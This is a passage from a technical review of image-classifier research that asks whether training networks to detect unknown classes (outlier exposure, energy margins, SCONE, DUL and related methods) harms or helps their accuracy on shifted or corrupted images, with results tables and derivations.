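These numbers do not match the main results. The error at zero weight is 9.55%, while plain training in the main comparison has an error of 12.65%. If zero weight meant extra fine-tuning on ordinary images alone, that might explain the lower error. It would not explain why entropy regularisation at its default weight has an error of 18.53% here and 27.43% in the main comparison, or why energy training does worse than entropy regularisation here but better in the main comparison. The trend within each column is more trustworthy than the error rates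 themselves.

The methods also used different learning rates. Entropy regularisation and energy margins started at 0.001 on CIFAR, while Zhang and colleagues' own method, decoupled uncertainty learning, mostly used 0.00005. A rate twenty times lower changes a pretrained network less. However, a low rate does not guarantee that accuracy is preserved, because WOODS used 0.0002 for ten epochs and still lost seven points.

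### Photographs from other collections

Li and colleagues found a loss of similar size in a separate experiment. They trained two ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using TIN-597 and a weight of 0.5. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds.

Li and colleagues tested accuracy under shift on three datasets. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with 15 types of artificial damage, including snow, fog, blur and noise. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain other photographs of the same kinds of object (they dropped the monkeys from STL-10 because CIFAR-10 has none). Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10 points across these datasets, and it lowered ordinary accuracy too. Detection improved on most of the unknown-class sets but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues attribute this exception to how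 much the digits differ from natural images.

This evidence strengthens the case because it comes from another group using another network, and because STL-10 and CINIC-10 are not artificial corruptions. But both collections include photographs from ImageNet, which is also the likely source of the TIN-597 outliers. A network that learned to be uncertain about anything resembling an ImageNet photograph would do badly on them for that reason alone. That can't explain the result on CIFAR-10-C, whose images all come from CIFAR-10. The evidence is also limited because Li and colleagues tried only one weight and one outlier set.

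They conclude that developers must choose deliberately between generalising to shifted inputs and detecting them, and that for noisy images or scans from a different hospital, many would prefer a correct answer to a flag. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disputes the assumption that a model should generalise to every covariate shift. Some artefacts make the task invalid, and in its experiments naturally occurring artefacts greatly reduced classification accuracy. On that view, lower confidence on a badly damaged image can be the right outcome, but a wrong label on an image that the plain network classified correctly is harder to defend.

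### Texture and overlapping classes

Zhang and colleagues tested the same 15 types of damage on CIFAR-10, and their results suggest another mechanism. The table gives error rates for plain training and for entropy regularisation with each outlier set.

| Damage | Plain | With ImageNet-RC | With TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.35% | 81.99% | 51.96% |
| Impulse noise | 44.07% | 70.93% | 56.49% |
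| JPEG compression | 18.61% | 21.37% | 41.25% |
| Snow | 14.39% | 22.41% | 18.57% |
| Fog | 9.61% | 11.43% | 10.56% |
| Changed contrast | 18.19% | 16.99% | 16.38% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.64% | 32.42% | 30.00% |

(A later summary in the paper prints the CIFAR-100 errors under a CIFAR-10 label, so its average for plain training is 48.0%.)

When the network was trained with ImageNet-RC, glass blur and the three kinds of noise accounted for about 70% of the total increase in error. Error under fog barely changed, and accuracy under changed contrast improved slightly. Error under JPEG compression more than doubled with TIN-597 but rose only slightly with ImageNet-RC. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100, where the JPEG error rose from 44.9% to 62.9% with TIN-597 but only to 48.8% with ImageNet-RC.

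Reliance on texture better explains why compression stands out with one outlier set and glass blur with the other than a general spread of uncertainty does. Simple outlier exposure can improve detection while making a network rely strongly on texture, and noise, blur and compression all change fine texture. The same reliance can make detection unreliable on images of unknown classes that share misleading features with the known classes.

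This seems to contradict Lee, Park and colleagues, who argued that training on outliers leads a network to ignore shared textures. Both effects are possible, because the loss discourages the use of textures that outliers share with the known classes and rewards the use of any texture that distinguishes the two. If the outliers carry compression marks that CIFAR-10 images lack, the network can learn to treat those marks as a sign of an outlier, and a compressed photograph of a car would then look like an outlier to it.

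Overlapping classes would make this worse. ImageNet-RC keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include many dog breeds as well as birds, cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10 has classes for all of these. The loss therefore trains the network to label a CIFAR-10 dog "dog" but to be completely uncertain about an ImageNet dog. Since both are dogs, the network can do this only by learning how the two datasets differ in appearance. Accuracy would hold up on ordinary test images, which look like the CIFAR-10 training images, but it could fall on noisy ones, because noise can remove that resemblance.

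Defenders can reasonably blame this on the outlier set rather than on detection training. The CIFAR-10 results support that view, since replacing ImageNet-RC with TIN-597 cut the accuracy loss on noisy images from 14.8 points to 6.8. The ImageNet-200 results support it too. There the known classes and the outliers don't overlap but come from the same collection, so the network can't exploit a difference in image quality. Entropy regularisation even lowered the average error over the 15 types of damage from 57.9% to 57.1%, and helped on 13 of them.

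Each of these comparisons changes more than the overlap. The two outlier sets differ in other ways, and the ImageNet-200 experiment used a different network, larger images and a detection task on which training helped much less. Replacing ImageNet-RC with TIN-597 made DPN worse on CIFAR-10 and hardly helped entropy regularisation on CIFAR-100. A cleaner test would remove the overlapping classes from ImageNet-RC, process both sets identically and retrain.

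### Losses on ordinary images

In *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give three causes for the smaller drop in accuracy that can occur on ordinary images.

They call the first "contradictory gradients." Classification training raises only the logit of the correct class. Outlier exposure also raises the logit of any class whose probability on an outlier is below 1/K. Energy training raises every logit, including those of the wrong classes, on known images whose energy is too high. Suppose an image has logits (4, 1, 0) but belongs to class 2. The classification loss pushes the logit of class 1 down with a slope of 0.94. With a margin of −5 and a weight of 0.1, the energy penalty pushes it back up with a slope of 0.17, which undoes almost a fifth of the correction.

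The second cause is that a logit is a poor measure of how typical an input is. It measures how far the features lie on one side of a dividing plane, not how close they are to the centre of the class. If two classes have centres at −1 and 1 on a line, a point at 10 gets a higher logit for the right-hand class than a point at 1 does, even though the point at 10 is far from both centres.

The third possible mechanism is that outlier exposure moves the features of outliers towards the space between classes during training. If an outlier starts on the far side of a class, such as cars, it may pass through that class on the way, and the network then has to give opposite answers for similar features. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional example containing two classes. This conflict might lower accuracy more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, since the features of shifted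 images are more likely to lie away from the class centre, but they did not measure accuracy on shifted images.

They compared the existing losses with their own, called ICE, which replaces the last layer with one based on distances to class centres. ICE pulls each known image towards its class centre and pushes each outlier away from the nearest centre. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images.

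| Training | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | – | 95.11% | 76.01% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.23% | 94.88% | 75.82% |
| Energy | 95.88% | 94.13% | 75.75% |
| ICE | 96.02% | 96.38% | 77.74% |

Energy training from scratch caused the largest loss, just under a point. Fine-tuning avoided this loss, which Wu and colleagues credit to its small learning rate, but fine-tuning also gave slightly weaker detection. The fine-tuned networks trained for ten more epochs than the plain network, which may account for some of their lead.

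The direction of the effect isn't settled either. Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers from scratch and gained nearly a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Wu and colleagues lost about a quarter of a point with the same loss function. ICE gained 1.27 points from scratch, so training with outliers does not always lower ordinary accuracy. These effects are much smaller than the drops of 7 to 15 points that Zhang and colleagues found for entropy regularisation on noisy CIFAR-10 images.

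Training for accuracy can also harm detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that advanced training recipes including mixup and CutMix make detection worse.

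## The case that one model can gain on both

Two groups have tried to train one network that detects unknown classes without losing accuracy on shifted images. Bai and colleagues think the accuracy loss comes from drawing the detector's boundary too close to the ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues, who measured the losses on noisy images, think it comes from raising the wrong kind of uncertainty.

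### Learning from wild data

Bai and colleagues train on wild data, the unlabelled inputs a network receives in use. They model it as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi_c-\pi_s)\,P_{\text{ID}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

In the main experiments, half of the wild images are noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, a tenth come from unknown classes, and the rest are ordinary. The training algorithm receives no labels that distinguish the three groups.

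Their method, SCONE, extends WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues introduced in 2022 for mixtures of ordinary and unknown-class inputs. WOODS flags an input when its energy is above zero, and solves

$$\min_\theta \Pr_{\text{wild}}[E(x)\le 0]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\text{ID}}[E(x)>0]\le\alpha,\quad \Pr_{\text{ID}}[\hat y(x)\neq y]\le\tau$$

It flags as much of the wild data as possible while flagging at most a share α of the ordinary training images and keeping classification error below τ. The limit on ordinary training images also restrains it from flagging similar images in the wild data, so if that data mixes sunny cars and deer, it has to flag the deer to flag more.

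This logic does not hold for snowy cars, because no constraint keeps WOODS from flagging them. Flagging them improves the training objective, and it requires raising their energy above zero. With ten equal logits, each logit must then be below −2.3. Training therefore pushes down all the logits of a snowy car, including the one for "car", and the classes become harder to tell apart.

SCONE changes one constraint. Ordinary images must have an energy below a negative margin η, instead of merely below zero:

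$$\Pr_{\text{ID}}[E(x)\ge\eta]\le\alpha$$

WOODS is the special case where η = 0. Bai and colleagues expect the margin to lower the energy of shifted images too, because those images lie close to ordinary ones. In practice, they replace the probabilities with smooth approximations.

### A guarantee for two classes

Suppose there are two classes with opposite logits, g/2 and −g/2, so that the sign of g decides the class. The energy is then

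$$E = -\log\left(e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}\right)$$

The energy falls as g moves away from zero in either direction, so a low energy means the point is far from the class boundary.

Suppose that every shifted point lies within a distance δ of an ordinary point with the same label, measured in a fixed feature space. Suppose also that g is L-Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then g differs by at most Lδ between the two points. If Lδ is 2 and the ordinary point has g = 2 or more on the correct side, the shifted point cannot cross the boundary. At g = 2, the energy is −log(e + e⁻¹), or −1.13. So if every ordinary point is correctly classified and meets an energy margin of −1.13 or lower, every shifted point keeps the right label.

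Proposition 3.1 in the SCONE paper requires η < −log 2 − Lδ/2, which is −1.69 in this example. This condition is correct but stricter than necessary, because the proof replaces the smaller of the two exponentials with the larger. Its threshold is at most log 2 (about 0.69) below the exact one.

The guarantee depends heavily on L staying fixed. Suppose an ordinary point has g = 1.5, which gives it an energy of −0.95 and misses the −1.13 margin. Doubling all the logits changes no decisions but lowers the point's energy to −1.55, which meets that margin. However, it also doubles L, so Lδ is now 4, the required margin falls to −2.02, and the point still misses it. The margin therefore helps only if something, such as a penalty on large weights, keeps the network from meeting it just by scaling up the logits.

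Opposite logits also rule out an easier way to satisfy the margin, raising every logit by the same amount. In the experiments, the energies of ordinary images fell from about −5 to about −16, and part of that drop could come from such a shared shift.

The proposition also states that the detector will accept the shifted points, but this is trivially true in this model. With opposite logits, the energy is at most −log 2, so a detector that flags only positive energies accepts every input, including deer. The proof shows how a margin can protect accuracy under shift, but not that the same network can also detect unknown classes, so the case for a joint gain rests on experiments.

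### SCONE against WOODS and plain training

With house numbers as the unknown class, SCONE reached 84.69% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images. That was 32 points higher than WOODS (52.76%), which had learned to flag the noisy images, and 9.6 points higher than plain training (75.05%). The table covers all five sets of unknown images. Plain training has the same noisy accuracy in every row, and its FPR95 is calculated from the energy score.

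| Unknown images | Noisy accuracy, WOODS | Noisy accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, plain | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 52.76% | 84.69% | 35.59% | 2.11% | 10.86% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 76.90% | 84.58% | 8.26% | 1.80% | 10.23% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 78.75% | 80.31% | 27.58% | 0.60% | 0.87% |
| Places365 scenes | 54.58% | 85.21% | 40.14% | 30.48% | 37.56% |
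| Textures | 83.14% | 85.56% | 52.79% | 39.10% | 37.15% |

SCONE beat plain training on noisy accuracy in all five cases and on detection in four. Ordinary accuracy changed little, from 94.84% with plain training to between 93.73% and 94.97% with SCONE. However, SCONE was not the best detector on every set. On textures, the Mahalanobis score reached an FPR95 of 15.00% without any retraining.

SCONE did not remove the conflict between the two goals, since WOODS still detected better on four of the five sets. The balance depends on the size of the margin. With house numbers, moving the margin from 0 to −2 raised accuracy on noisy data only from 52.76% to 58.47%, while moving it to −10 raised accuracy to 84.69%. Moving it from −10 to −20 left accuracy unchanged but raised FPR95 from 10.86% to 19.04%.

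With a detection threshold of zero, WOODS flagged 58.5% of the wild images, close to the 60% that were noisy or from unknown classes. With a margin of −10, the detector flagged 17.3% at the same threshold. If those included all the unknown-class images, it flagged only about 8% of the images from known classes. Bai and colleagues use this sudden drop to choose the margin, so they don't need labelled noisy images.

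The shape of the smoothed loss may explain why the drop is so sudden. The pressure to flag a wild image is strongest near zero energy and fades quickly on either side. With the scale of the loss set to 1, its slope is 0.20 at an energy of −1, 0.007 at −5 and about one ten-millionth at −16. Once the margin has lowered the energy of the noisy images along with that of the ordinary ones, the flagging term barely affects them. This would explain why SCONE stops harming performance on noisy images, but not why the model classifies them more accurately than it does under plain training.

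### Having seen the test corruption

SCONE trains on unlabeled images with the same Gaussian noise as the test images. Plain training uses no images with this noise. Bai and colleagues varied the share of noisy images in the wild data while keeping the unknown-class share at a tenth.

| Noisy share of wild data | Noisy accuracy, WOODS | Noisy accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.44% | 76.52% | 1.60% |
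| 10% | 73.65% | 78.27% | 10.61% |
| 20% | 65.55% | 80.70% | 9.97% |
| 50% | 52.76% | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| 90% | 52.84% | 86.18% | 13.68% |

Without any noisy images, SCONE gained 1.5 points over plain training. WOODS gained almost the same, so the margin contributed almost nothing, and the 100 extra epochs of training could explain the rest of the gain. About 8 of the 9.6 points in the main result therefore depended on training with noisy images. Mixup, which did not train on them, reached 79.17%, more than SCONE did when a tenth of the wild data was noisy. But its detection was very poor, with an FPR95 of 97.33% on house numbers.

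The 0% row is still encouraging for detection training. With house numbers as outliers, both methods detected unknown images almost perfectly and lost no accuracy on noise that was absent from training.

Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 19 kinds of damage, each time using the same kind in the wild data and the test. On average, accuracy rose from 81.7% with WOODS to 90.3% with SCONE, but FPR95 worsened from 1.6% to 7.6%. The accuracy gain was largest where WOODS did badly. Under glass blur, accuracy rose from 38.22% to 69.32%. Under snow, it rose from 88.10% to 90.85%, while FPR95 worsened from 2.42% to 13.22%. Under defocus blur, SCONE added only 0.1 points of accuracy, and FPR95 worsened from 0.88% to 11.19%. These results do not include plain training or tests on kinds of damage missing from a network's wild data.

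On 100 ImageNet classes with Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 44.46% with WOODS to 65.34% with SCONE, and FPR95 rose from 10.50% to 27.13%. This comparison also lacks a plain baseline.

PACS, a set of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, tests a change in style rather than damage to the images, and this time the comparison includes plain training. SCONE averaged 86.4% and plain training 85.7%. SCONE was 5.9 points better on cartoons and 0.4 better on paintings, but 1.6 worse on photographs and 1.8 worse on sketches. Bai and colleagues do not say whether SCONE was trained on unlabelled images in the test style for this comparison. If it was, it had information that the other methods lacked.

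### Reruns by another group

Zhang and colleagues ran SCONE themselves, training it with ImageNet-RC or TIN-597 as outliers and without noisy images. The table shows its accuracy on noisy images.

| Known classes | Outliers | Plain training | SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 87.35% | 78.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.35% | 84.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 55.95% | 56.73% |
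| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 55.95% | 52.70% |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 74.84% | 74.91% |

SCONE lost accuracy in three of the five settings. The small gain on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence of improvement, since the standard deviation between runs was 4.66 points.

Unlike the original experiment, this rerun left out the shifted images that SCONE is designed to learn from. It also set the margin to 1, although Bai and colleagues had found that SCONE needed about 10. Zhang and colleagues were also comparing SCONE with their own method. Still, their rerun shows that SCONE is not a safe default for someone who has outliers but no examples of the coming shift. The contrast with the 0% row above, where SCONE lost nothing, also suggests that the choice of outliers matters, since house numbers share no classes with CIFAR-10 while ImageNet-RC shares several.

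### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), Zhang and colleagues' method, needs outliers but no shifted images. Its network produces a Dirichlet distribution over possible class probabilities instead of one set of probabilities. The network outputs the distribution's parameters, a positive number α_k for each class. The predicted probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters.

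The parameters (80, 10, 10) and (8, 1, 1) both predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). They differ in how firmly the network holds that prediction. With (80, 10, 10), the distribution is tightly packed around it, as if it rested on 100 observations. With (8, 1, 1), it is as if there had been only ten, and quite different class probabilities remain plausible. Zhang and colleagues call this distributional uncertainty and measure it with the differential entropy,

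$$h = \sum_k \ln\Gamma(\alpha_k)-\ln\Gamma(\alpha_0)-\sum_k(\alpha_k-1)\big(\psi(\alpha_k)-\psi(\alpha_0)\big)$$

where α₀ is the sum of the parameters, Γ is the gamma function and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. The result is −4.24 for (80, 10, 10) and −2.62 for (8, 1, 1). The highest possible value for three classes is −0.69, which belongs to the flat distribution (1, 1, 1).

A detector can use h as its score while the classifier uses the predicted probabilities. Training can then raise h on a deer without changing the probabilities, so a snowy car with similar features can keep its label. DPN does not separate the score from the probabilities, because its flat target for outliers also makes the predicted classes equally likely.

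DUL starts from a finished classifier and fine-tunes it. In its usual form, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\lambda\max\big(0,\;h_0+m-h\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_0\big)\Big]$$

Here h₀ and p₀ are the distributional uncertainty and predicted probabilities that the original network gave the same outlier, and m is a margin. The λ term trains the network to raise the uncertainty by m, while the γ term penalises any change in the predicted probabilities. If an outlier starts at (80, 10, 10) and m is 2, moving to (8, 1, 1) cuts the uncertainty shortfall from 2 to 0.38 without adding any γ penalty.

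Zhang and colleagues set the margin to 30 for their CIFAR-10 experiments. With ten classes, h cannot exceed −12.8, and it averaged about −21 for ordinary images, so the target is normally out of reach. The loss therefore keeps pushing the uncertainty up, towards the flat distribution, and only the KL term holds the predictions in place. How well the two kinds of uncertainty separate depends on the weights λ and γ, which were set to 0.3 and 2.

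### Gains, or no loss

The loss has no term for improving accuracy on shifted images, so one would expect DUL to preserve accuracy rather than raise it. The table gives accuracy on noisy images, with standard deviations over five runs for CIFAR and three for ImageNet-200. The plain FPR95 uses the energy score.

| Known classes | Outliers | Noisy accuracy, plain | Noisy accuracy, DUL | FPR95, plain | FPR95, DUL |
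|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 87.35 ± 0.58% | 88.01 ± 0.54% | 32.45% | 5.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 87.35 ± 0.58% | 87.93 ± 0.62% | 32.45% | 6.87% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 55.95 ± 1.38% | 56.27 ± 1.82% | 67.42% | 12.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 55.95 ± 1.38% | 56.19 ± 1.53% | 67.42% | 23.32% |
| ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-800 | 74.84 ± 0.47% | 75.59 ± 0.12% | 51.94% | 49.14% |

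(The paper's main table gives different spreads for CIFAR, such as 0.29 in place of 0.54 on CIFAR-10 and 3.29 in place of 1.82 on CIFAR-100. These look like variances, since they are close to the squares of the standard deviations.)

Detection clearly improved on CIFAR, but the changes in accuracy are too small to call gains. If the runs are independent, a rough 95% interval for the accuracy difference is −0.2 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC and −0.3 to 1.8 points on ImageNet-200. All five differences are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but they are not independent of each other, because the two CIFAR-10 rows share the same plain networks and so do the two CIFAR-100 rows.

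The tests with 15 kinds of damage support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the average error was 23.64% with plain training and 23.71% or 24.08% with DUL, depending on the outliers. On CIFAR-100, it was 48.03% with plain training and 47.73% or 48.01% with DUL. The apparent gain under mild Gaussian noise disappeared under the stronger noise of this benchmark, where the CIFAR-10 error was 53.35% before training with ImageNet-RC and 53.46% after. On ImageNet-200, DUL lowered the average error from 57.9% to 56.9%, but WOODS and entropy regularisation reached 57.0% and 57.1%, so separating the uncertainties can explain little of the improvement.

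Extra training may explain even the small differences. On CIFAR, DUL gets at least 20 epochs of fine-tuning that the plain network doesn't. When Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the older detection losses, the network with that weight set to zero reached 90.45% on noisy images, above DUL's 88.01%, though the figures may not be comparable.

Avoiding a drop is still a substantial result, because entropy regularisation lost almost 15 points on CIFAR-10 with the same outliers. Zhang and colleagues tested the reason for this difference by adding their KL term to the older loss functions.

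| Training on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy margins | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| Energy margins with the KL term | 87.45% | 6.17% |
| Entropy regularisation | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Entropy regularisation with the KL term | 87.41% | 29.56% |

Using a KL term to hold the predictions on outliers steady restored accuracy in both cases. With energy margins, detection stayed good, because the energy can rise while the class probabilities stay the same. With entropy regularisation, detection collapsed, because that loss works only by flattening the probabilities, which the KL term prevents. The energy result is the paper's best evidence that good detection does not have to reduce accuracy on noisy images. It also shows that a Dirichlet distribution is not essential, since the energy can change independently of the class probabilities.

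The separation does more to keep a noisy image's label correct than to keep a detector from rejecting the image. As Zhang and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, DUL's average distributional uncertainty rose from −21.23 to −14.58, most of the way to its maximum. With that score, a very noisy car would be hard to tell from an unknown object, even if the classifier still labelled it correctly.

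### Other ways to train for both

Other joint methods avoid using the test shift by inventing shifts of their own. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains*, who are not the group behind Tent, train on images from several styles and test on a style the network has never seen. Their method, SODIUM, first learns to split an image into its content and its style. It then redraws each image in a random new style and penalises the distance between the features of the two versions:

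$$R_{\text{DG}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert_2\big]$$

Here g(x) stands for the network's features, and x′ is the redrawn image. SODIUM also blends the content of different classes to create artificial outliers and applies an energy-margin loss to them, so each goal has its own training signal. The network must produce the same features for a dog when it is redrawn as a cartoon, and must give a high energy to a blend of a dog and an elephant. On coloured digits, PACS and a third benchmark, VLCS, Wang and colleagues claim better detection than methods built only for new styles, with "comparable" classification accuracy.

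*CRoFT* (2024) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text. It trains only two small linear layers, one for images and one for text, and uses an adversarial procedure to generate shifted image features. The loss term meant to help detection treats original and shifted features alike. The reported FPR95 is up to 25.3% lower than CLIP's. This figure is more informative than the usual one because it measures how well the score separates unknown classes from shifted images of known classes, such as the deer from the snowy car. *CRoFT* claims "comparable or even better" accuracy under shift.

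Like DUL, these two methods are mostly reported to improve detection without reducing accuracy. SCONE's large accuracy gain came with access to the test corruption, and methods without examples of the shift have less to learn from. SCONE's 84.69% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a network would perform in unexpected weather.

Joint training was still unusual in 2025. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, describes methods that handle the two shifts separately and calls for a single framework to cover both. *TrustLoRA* (2025) argues that the goal of accepting every shifted image from a known class can be unsafe, because the network will misclassify some of them. It aims to accept only the images the network classifies correctly.

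Wang and Li (2024), in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, use the same kind of wild data as SCONE but start from a graph. Each point in the graph is an altered version of an image, for example cropped or blurred. Two points have a strong link if they are likely to come from the same original image, or if they come from labelled images of the same class. The network learns features that reproduce these links. In simplified form, with a single weight for all the links, the loss is

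$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{linked}}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

The first term pulls linked images together, and the second pushes random pairs towards having unrelated features.

Their example uses sketches of angels and tigers as the known data, paintings of both as the covariate shift, and pandas as the unknown class. An alteration has chance ρ of keeping both class and style, α of changing only the style, β of changing only the class, and γ of changing both. The link between a sketched angel and a painted angel is then 2ρα + γ² + 2γβ, and the link between a sketched angel and a sketched tiger is 2ρβ + γ² + 2γα. For illustrative relative values of ρ = 1, α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, these are 0.60 and 0.21, so the sketched angel is linked more strongly to the painted angel despite the difference in style. If α and β are swapped,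 its link to the sketched tiger is stronger, and the features may separate sketches from paintings before they separate angels from tigers. Success on both goals depends on choosing alterations that are more likely to change style than class.

Wang and Li report an FPR95 that is 8.34% lower than SCONE's, averaged over five sets of unknown images, along with strong accuracy under shift. Their loss does not use energy, confidence or any other detection score.

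## Whether the detection signal causes the joint gains

Wang and Li's result, and SCONE's dependence on noisy images in its wild data, suggest that a network can improve at both tasks for reasons unrelated to the detection score. The scores also may not measure unfamiliarity, in which case it is hard to see why feeding them back into training should help.

### Doubt about the label is not doubt about the source

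Li and colleagues argue that most detectors measure unusual features or uncertainty about the label, and that neither shows that an input comes from a different distribution. When they trained a small network only on cars and trucks, it labelled dogs "truck" as confidently as it did real trucks.

Li and colleagues tested how well the features of four ImageNet networks could separate known from unknown images. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both kinds of image, although a real detector would not have the unknown images to train on. The oracle still could not fully separate the two on difficult test sets, and Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible. For the largest network they tried, ViT-G/14 with DINOv2 pre-training, this error (one minus the AUROC) was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the thousand ImageNet classes. This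 means that when the oracle ranked a known image against an unknown one, it got the order wrong for more than one pair in 20.

Even when the right features exist, a detector has to find them. Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the features and chose how many to keep by testing what worked best on the unknown images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by over 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know which unknown inputs to expect can't make this choice in advance.

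Logit scores can be low on images from known classes and high on images from unknown ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on the same desk, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. On a class of textures called "Striped", the networks were as confident as on ordinary ImageNet images, so the scores did about as well as guessing. Over 14 networks and three unknown sets, the average FPR95 of the softmax score was 66.5%.

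One of their examples is less convincing. They took BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions. BART's FPR95 was at least 95% with every logit score. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and the model should accept the sentence pairs if it labels them correctly.

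The scores can also depend on how the images were prepared. Mariani and colleagues resized the same photographs of unknown classes in several ways and found that the Mahalanobis score detected them much more easily when the resizing added noise. They also found that networks better at flagging unknown classes tended to be better at flagging new photographs of known classes. A training loss that rewards a score sensitive to resizing noise could teach a network to recognise that noise, which would not help it classify a car in snow.

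Modelling the data more accurately, as JEM tries to do, may not solve this. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. An accurate model of breed frequencies would therefore rate every dog as much more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help detect an airplane.

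### More data, and an extra class

Some researchers try to avoid the confusion by measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the network's weights θ. It is one part of the total:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta)$$

The last term is the epistemic part. Suppose two equally plausible networks give a dog probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for "car" and "truck". Their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The difference, 0.37, is the epistemic part, and it comes from the networks' disagreement. If both networks had given (0.5, 0.5), the total entropy would be the same but the epistemic part would be zero.

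Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though unknown classes remain. They trained a linear layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using an approximate distribution over its weights. With more data, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened toward the level of a single network.

That experiment varied only the last layer, on top of fixed features. Whole networks trained separately can still behave differently on unfamiliar data. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained several networks of the same design from different random seeds. All had low loss on known data, but their losses on unfamiliar data differed widely, and averaging their features or logits improved detection. More known data determines how a network handles known inputs, but not necessarily unfamiliar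 ones.

Another proposed remedy is to train the network on outliers labelled as an extra "unknown" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the method works only when the outliers in training resemble those in use. But two classes are a very small sample of possible outliers, and the original outlier exposure experiments had already shown that detection improved when the outliers came from more classes.

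### What survives the criticism

Most of these failures concern classifiers that trained only on their known classes. Training on outliers encourages the network to learn features that separate them from those classes. Li and colleagues themselves found that outlier exposure improved detection on most unknown sets. The network can represent "none of these" even though, as they object, it still has only known classes to choose from. Its logits can all fall by the same amount, which changes the energy score but not the class probabilities.

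The oracle's 5% error can also be read more favourably, as a sign that the largest network's features contain most of the information a detector needs. The lowest achievable error may be below 5%, since the oracle was linear and a curved boundary might separate more inputs.

Also, not all scores confuse doubt about whether an image is unknown with doubt about whether its classification is correct. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how well detectors separate unknown images from known images that the network classified correctly, and from known images that it misclassified. It also measured how well each score separates correct classifications from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for three detectors. One uses the distance to the nearest training features, and GRAM uses statistics of the activations at many layers.

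| Score | Right or wrong answer | Unknown or correctly classified | Unknown or misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The softmax score behaves as Li and colleagues describe, but GRAM detects unknown images equally well whether or not the network classifies the known ones correctly. This is good for detection but a problem for the claim about robustness, because a score that carries no information about whether an answer is right cannot directly guide training toward more right answers. Any gain in accuracy would have to come indirectly, through better features.

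### Better features without a detection score

If better features are the cause, a network might acquire them in some other way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, added a task to ordinary classification. They rotated each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and had the network predict the rotation as well as the class. The combined loss is

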